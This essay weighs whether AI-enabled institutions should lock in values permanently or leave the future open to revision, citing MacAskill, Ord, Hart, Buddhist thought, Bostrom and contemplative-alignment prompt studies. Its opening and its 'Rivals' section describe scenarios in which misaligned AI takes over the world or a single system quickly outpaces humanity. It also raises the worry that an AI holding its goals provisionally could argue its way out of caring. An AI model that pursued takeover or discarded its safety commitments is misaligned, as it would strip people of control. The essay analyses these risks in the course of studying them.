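A critic can't conclude from the difficulty of aligning AI that the future will stay open. Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than to leave ordinary, changeable politics in place. They don't discuss how stable that rule would be, but misaligned systems, like aligned ones, could copy themselves and correct errors.

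### Rivals

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) attacks the assumption of dominance in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. He quotes the premise that a large majority of the world's powers would agree to set up the institution, and calls it a utopian hope for something close to world peace. He also criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting institutions. Writing allowed ideas to last for thousands of years, as MacAskill notes, but it also greatly increased their variety.

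Schliesser's first point is a good reason to doubt that such an agreement will come soon. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the institution would be feasible if the powers did agree, and Finnveden and colleagues claim only that. Dominance could also come about without an agreement. MacAskill thinks progress during an intelligence explosion would be so fast that a small lead could become decisive. Hanson is sceptical of this too. He thinks only one of the scenarios MacAskill describes could lead to a takeover, the one in which a single AI system very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he has long considered that unlikely.

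Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, though he calls his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". A government with complete control of its own territory could still be attacked from outside. He suggests that this threat might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. He isn't confident that any of these will happen. A reader of MacAskill's summary raised a similar doubt, asking whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would still be subject to natural selection, especially if some chose to create successors unlike themselves.

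Continual competition would not necessarily keep the future open. Karnofsky points out that it might fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, who would do little except compete for resources. This would be a form of lock-in under the definition Finnveden and colleagues use, even though nobody would have chosen it and individual winners would come and go. Heraclitus thought that the world's order lasts through conflict, so he might have found this outcome less surprising than a world government that abolished conflict.

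Aliens would be a threat even to a government that ruled the whole Earth. Hanson expects our descendants to meet competitors from elsewhere in roughly a billion years, and says that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues also expect any meeting to be billions of years away. If attackers had the advantage, nobody can say what would survive. In about 150 billion years, however, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled those galaxies would never meet an outsider again. To have an even chance of lasting until then, it would have to keep its average risk of failure to about 1 in 2 billion per century.

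## Plans for the future that leave room for revision

An institution run by AI might be able to keep the same values for millions of years, but people would still have to decide whether they wanted it to. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such institutions are feasible, without taking a firm position on whether they are desirable. Locking in bad values could be as disastrous as extinction, though people might reasonably want to settle some things permanently.

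### The case for making something permanent

If a single weapon could bring down civilisation, a ban that lapses for ten years might be little better than no ban. Finnveden and colleagues think that groups with very different values could agree to rule out such catastrophes permanently. They also mention basic human rights as a candidate for permanent protection. People who have no idea what the far future should be like might still want to guarantee their descendants good conditions for thinking about it.

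A permanent rule can also prevent worse kinds of permanence. A society that leaves every question open allows someone to settle them all for good, and over enough centuries somebody probably will. Someone who dislikes lock-in therefore has a reason to lock in at least a barrier against anyone imposing inflexible values on everybody else.

People might also build a permanent order for a more selfish reason. AGI could speed up politics and technology so much that people live through many wars and upheavals in one lifetime. Rulers who only wanted to reach old age safely might then need far more stable institutions than today's. Much of the work would come at the start, in enforcing treaties and checking essential AI systems, and making the institutions last a hundred times longer might take little extra effort. This better explains why people might build a permanent order than why they should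 want one. A government designed to get everyone through thirty dangerous years could last thousands of years without anyone having decided that it should.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

The usual argument against making a perfected world permanent is that its founders might be wrong. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, and says that committing to one vision now "would be a great mistake". In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he supports this with the record of earlier utopias, arguing that each generation has been confident it knew what a perfect society would look like, and that its descendants have found its errors obvious.

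MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that its future, if it survives, would be only 10 per cent as good as the best achievable. Making survival certain would add 2 per cent of the value of that best future (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent). On these figures, a safe and pleasant order that could never improve would deprive people of most of the value they could have had. But the figures assume that the best futures are vastly better than a peaceful society without poverty or disease. Anyone who thinks such a society is about as good as life gets has less reason to keep looking for something better.

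Even careful planners would probably get something wrong. If they have a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of ten independent questions, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of being right about all ten.

Leaving the answers open to revision doesn't always help, because later generations can also abandon a good rule. Suppose each generation has a 50 per cent chance of correcting a bad rule and a 10 per cent chance of spoiling a good one. In the long run the rule will be good 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) of the time, or about 83 per cent. Founders with a 90 per cent chance of being right would do better to make the rule permanent. If later generations spoil a good rule only 2 per cent of the time, the long-run figure rises to about 96 per cent, and the same founders would do better to leave the rule open.

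A rule is a good candidate for permanence if its founders are more likely to be right about it than the people who would later revise it. A ban on slavery probably qualifies, but a theory of what rights AI systems should have almost certainly doesn't. Founders have to judge their own reliability, though, and they can be sure of a rule that is wrong, as Carolina's Proprietors presumably were when they gave freemen absolute power over their slaves.

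### What stays fixed, and who decides

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity postpone choosing its long-term future. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then set about achieving it. Ord calls the second stage the long reflection. During this stage, humanity would keep the risk low and take no large irreversible steps without enough confidence in where they led. People could change their opinions freely, and ideally everyone would take part.

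Ord hoped that people would reach a final answer or, failing that, the best compromise between views that reason couldn't reconcile. The long reflection therefore keeps options open partly so that people can eventually make a good final choice. Wells's kinetic utopia, by contrast, was meant to lead only to further stages.

Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that ordinary life is full of irreversible change, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take a very intrusive world government, and such a government might prefer never to end the reflection. Ord's defenders could reply that only a few changes, such as sending out spacecraft that nobody can call back, are drastic enough to need preventing. Blocking only those would require a much weaker government, but somebody would still have to decide which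 ones they were.

MacAskill, who has also promoted the long reflection, now treats it as one version of a more general aim he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a route. A viatopia might include material plenty, very little risk of catastrophe and good ways of settling disagreements. MacAskill contrasts this with Popper's piecemeal approach of solving the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks that when many huge problems arrive together, Popper's approach gives too little guidance on questions such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make better decisions.

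A more modest proposal is to put expiry dates on important decisions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, 20 years unless people reauthorise them. He adds that, because AI systems may think much faster than humans, a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

Jefferson proposed something similar in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Rounding up to 19 years, he concluded that any constitution or law enforced for longer was "an act of force and not of right". By coincidence, Elkins and colleagues later found that the median lifespan of constitutions is also 19 years. Madison replied that a government that expired so often would lose the respect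 that comes with age, and that the country might have no government between one constitution and the next. He also pointed out that people borrow for improvements that benefit their descendants, who can fairly inherit some of the debt.

Jefferson based his argument on the rights of the living, whereas MacAskill bases his mainly on ignorance. He thinks temporary commitments make most sense where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with AI rights, the use of resources in space and the control of any national or international project to build AGI. His example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and their temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements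 came into force four years later.

However, a temporary law can have permanent effects. If a 20-year licence allows a company to send self-copying machines to other stars, the machines will keep going after the licence expires. MacAskill therefore also wants to delay large-scale expansion into space. Such restrictions could be temporary too, or begin only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

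Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It would need much of the same technology as an institution that locked in particular values, but the stored judges and loyal AI systems would protect the vote instead of the founders' opinions about what the result should be.

| Proposal | Fixed | Open to change | Who decides |
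|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban or right | The ban or right | Everything else | The founders, then whoever interprets the rule |
| Long reflection | Safety and a bar on rash irreversible steps | Opinions about the best future | Ideally all of humanity |
| Temporary commitments | The expiry date | The law or institution | Whoever can reauthorise it |
| Endorsed change only | The approved ways of making changes | Whatever those ways can reach | Voters, or those who carry out the moral reflection |

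### The one rule that has to last

Suppose a majority votes to abolish voting. An institution that accepts the result stops being open to revision, and one that rejects it has made a rule that voters can't change.

Expiry dates lead to the same problem. If every law expires after 20 years unless people renew it, the rule requiring this must either expire too or be a permanent law itself. If it can expire, and each generation of legislators has a 99 per cent chance of renewing it, it has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. Once it lapses, a legislature can pass a law that never expires.

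The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar choice in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A parliament with "continuing" power can pass any law except one that binds later parliaments. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can also bind its successors, but it can use that power to give the power away. A parliament therefore cannot have unlimited power to bind the future and also a guarantee that its successors will be equally free.

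Openness needs a rule that lasts, but people could still be free to repeal it. Every generation might be able to drop the expiry rule and choose not to. As with the line of good kings, this could go on for ever only if the risk of repeal shrank fast enough with each generation. Civic habit might achieve that for a while, but over millions of years, most founders would probably prefer a rule that nobody could repeal.

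A plan that restricts later changes needs someone to apply the restrictions, for example by judging whether a new law is really new or whether an election was free enough to count. Early Buddhist monks had trouble with a much simpler case. Before he died, the Buddha told Ānanda that the monks could abolish the minor rules if they wished, but Ānanda forgot to ask which ones were minor. According to the monastic code, the senior monks couldn't agree on this at the council after the Buddha's death. They decided to keep all the rules and add no new ones, partly because laypeople might otherwise say that the discipline had ended with their teacher's funeral. The monks had permission to revise the rules but no procedure for doing so, and they ended up with a fixed code.

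### Must the doctrines object to it?

A Buddhist can argue that the doctrine of impermanence applies to a rule allowing revision, such as a constitutional clause on amendments, as much as to any other rule. People create it at a particular time, and it lasts only while officials or machines uphold it, so it is conditioned and may not last. People can also become attached to it. In a well-known early discourse, the Buddha compares his teaching to a raft, which a traveller should use to cross a river and then leave behind. Buddhists who see even his teaching this way have little reason to treat an amendment clause as permanent.

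But all three traditions also describe something constant about change. Heraclitus's fire kindles and goes out in regular measures, and the *yi* in the Yijing's title can mean constancy as well as change. An early Buddhist discourse says that the impermanence of conditioned things is a fixed law, whether or not a Buddha appears to teach it. On this view, a permanent rule that lets everything else change is compatible with all three doctrines.

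The second answer is right that a rule can stay constant while what it governs changes. But people have to maintain a rule of revision, whereas the regularities in these doctrines hold without anyone's help. A Buddhist should therefore doubt any promise that the rule *will* last forever, but need not deny that people should try to keep it going. The parable of the raft doesn't count against trying either, because the raft is left behind only after the crossing, and a society that will always make mistakes never finishes crossing.

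### Hershock on effortless satisfaction

A permanent right to revise is much less useful if people can no longer work out for themselves what they want. Hershock, a Buddhist philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, fears something like this in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025). He objects to the idea that AI is leading humanity into a future of "nearly effortless satisfaction and frictionless choice".

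Hershock argues that online platforms learn what matters to people from what holds their attention, then use this to predict their wishes and increasingly to shape them. People who can't control their attention can't freely form intentions, so it becomes hard to tell choice from compulsion. Buddhists cultivate control of attention through effort, and Hershock thinks systems designed for convenience and craving wear it away. He accepts that AI could help to end hunger and extend healthcare. But he argues that a system that perfectly gave people what they wanted would also amplify the conflicts among their values, so making AI obedient wouldn't be enough.

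Hershock also rejects a single global system of ethics, because every system has blind spots. He would prefer different traditions to contribute to one another's flourishing, like species in an ecosystem, rather than merely coexist, like species in a zoo. This is a reason to keep several moral traditions alive during a long reflection, since adherents of each may notice errors that the others miss.

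He doesn't measure how much AI weakens attention in his essay, and effort isn't always valuable, since carrying water that a pipe could deliver makes nobody freer. He is more convincing about the particular skills people need to question their own wishes. His objection depends little on impermanence. A world of effortless satisfaction that lasted forever would be just as bad by his standards, and perhaps worse, because its inhabitants would have lost the ability to want anything else.

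### Would anything be worth doing?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where technology is complete, society is just and machines do every task better than people can. People would lose more than their jobs. Today they can fill their leisure with exercise, learning or raising children, but in a solved world a drug could keep them fit, a device could teach them French and a robot could be the better parent. Almost nothing would be worth doing merely as a means to something else.

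Bostrom thinks pleasure would survive easily, and so would the *feeling* of interest, since people could alter their own minds to never be bored. It is harder to say whether their lives would really be interesting. Someone permanently fascinated by counting blades of grass would feel no boredom, but an observer might still think something was missing. Bostrom suggests people may need less novelty than they suppose. Nothing in adult life is as new as a baby's discovery that there are objects and other people, yet adults don't usually think their lives stopped being worthwhile after infancy.

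Purpose is harder still. People could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole with a club. They could even have a strong desire for some goal implanted, so that they had a real reason to pursue it. Some purposes might also survive without such measures. If a friend wants *you* to sing at her wedding, or a tradition requires its own members to carry it on, a machine can't do it instead.

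Hershock would probably see an implanted purpose as the last stage of what he fears, in which machines supply people's intentions as well as satisfy them. But a person who freely chose the goal and could later drop it would be in a much better position than someone whose wishes a platform had shaped without their noticing. If Bostrom is right that a solved world need not be empty, boredom is a weaker objection to a permanent order than the risk of error. It also seems wise to let the inhabitants decide, since they would know better than the designers whether their lives felt pointless.

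### AI systems that hold their goals lightly

Another way to keep the future open is to build willingness to revise into the AI systems themselves. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes four principles, drawn mainly from Buddhism. Mindfulness means a system monitors its own processes for harmful subgoals. Emptiness means it treats its goals and beliefs as provisional. Non-duality means it doesn't draw a sharp line between its own interests and those of others, and boundless care means it tries to reduce all suffering. The paper suggests building these principles into a system's design, a written charter that guides its training, or the rewards it receives for its reasoning.

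Laukkonen and colleagues give a mathematical form to emptiness, the principle closest to impermanence. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a system multiplies its prior belief *p*(*s*) in a state *s* by how well *s* predicts the evidence. They raise the prior to a power, *p*(*s*)^α, and a value of α below 1 makes old beliefs count for less. For example, a system might start with odds of 9 to 1 that its plan is good, then see evidence four times as likely if the plan is bad. With α = 1, the odds become 9 to 4, so the system still gives the plan a 69 per cent chance of being good. With α = 1/2, the prior odds shrink to 3 to 1 and the final odds are 3 to 4, which lowers that chance to 43 per cent, and the system now considers the plan more likely bad than good.

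They describe a belief in impermanence as a belief that the world is volatile, which should make a system learn faster from new evidence. They add that this belief "is itself impermanent", though fresh evidence would keep renewing it. They also want any charter to let the system question the charter's own clauses on emptiness.

A low α weakens good commitments along with bad ones, so a clever argument for doing harm would have more effect. Boundless care is supposed to prevent this. But if care is provisional too, the system could reason its way out of it, and if it isn't, it is one more permanent rule. The proposal has the same difficulty as the expiry dates.

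Laukkonen and colleagues ran a pilot test on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using 100 harmful prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. They compared the model's ordinary answers with its answers under six kinds of contemplative instruction, and another language model scored each answer on seven criteria. Most of the instructions improved scores by a statistically significant amount, and combining contemplative principles worked especially well on topics such as self-harm and hate speech.

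These results are encouraging but narrow. The baseline had no added instructions, so any request to reflect carefully before answering might have produced the same improvement. The test also measured single answers to harmful requests, which reveal little about whether a system would remain willing to revise its goals over years. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks measure outward behaviour, and say that tests of belief revision and self-monitoring still need to be developed.

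In a later study of newer models, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six companies a 171-word prompt containing the same four principles. The models then described the world as safer and more alive on an 18-item questionnaire, with medium-sized effects (0.58 and 0.63 standard deviations). More than half of their positions shifted on a longer survey. For example, they agreed more often that truth is relative and less often that achievement is the purpose of life. The researchers also tested the models on 300 hazardous requests in six areas, including biology and chemistry, and report that the prompt improved safety.

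Laukkonen worked on both studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The Buddhist-inspired prompt was compared with prompts only a sentence long, such as "You are a philosopher," so length or detail could explain part of the difference. Sprigler (2026), in *Toward Contemplative LLM*, writes that it is still hard to assess systematically whether contemplative principles improve alignment, because models and benchmarks change so quickly. The evidence so far suggests that a Buddhist-inspired prompt can make some models' answers safer, but nobody has shown that it makes an AI system's values easier to correct.

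### Error and clinging

Most of these proposals are based on human fallibility, which has nothing to do with impermanence. A mistake that founders lock in does more harm if their order lasts forever than if it collapses after a century. People who were certain that nothing has to end would therefore have even more reason to check their plans.

Buddhists add that clinging to what will pass causes suffering. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, often hope to preserve their individual personalities indefinitely. In *Personal Immortality in Transhumanism and Ancient Indian Philosophy*, Buben (2017) argues that early Buddhism conflicts with this hope because it objects to attachment to a shifting personal self, not to immortality as such. A person can reach nirvana and go on living. By the same reasoning, a Buddhist could live contentedly in a very long-lasting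 city, and the city's duration would be a problem only for someone who depended on it.

Each of the two reasons can apply without the other. Suppose a society is certain to last forever, but its founders misunderstood justice. Their fallibility is a reason they shouldn't have made it permanent, but no one will suffer from its passing. Now suppose a society is excellent in every respect and will end in 300 years. There is nothing to correct, but citizens who can't bear to lose it may spend those centuries in dread, or do terrible things to postpone the end.

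Mistakes and attachment call for different remedies. Expiry dates and free elections help people correct mistakes, but a citizen can cling to a 20-year law as tightly as to a permanent one. Meditation might loosen that attachment without revealing that the law is unjust. And a person free of clinging could still support a permanent ban on a weapon, and check every day that it was secure, because other people would suffer if the ban failed.
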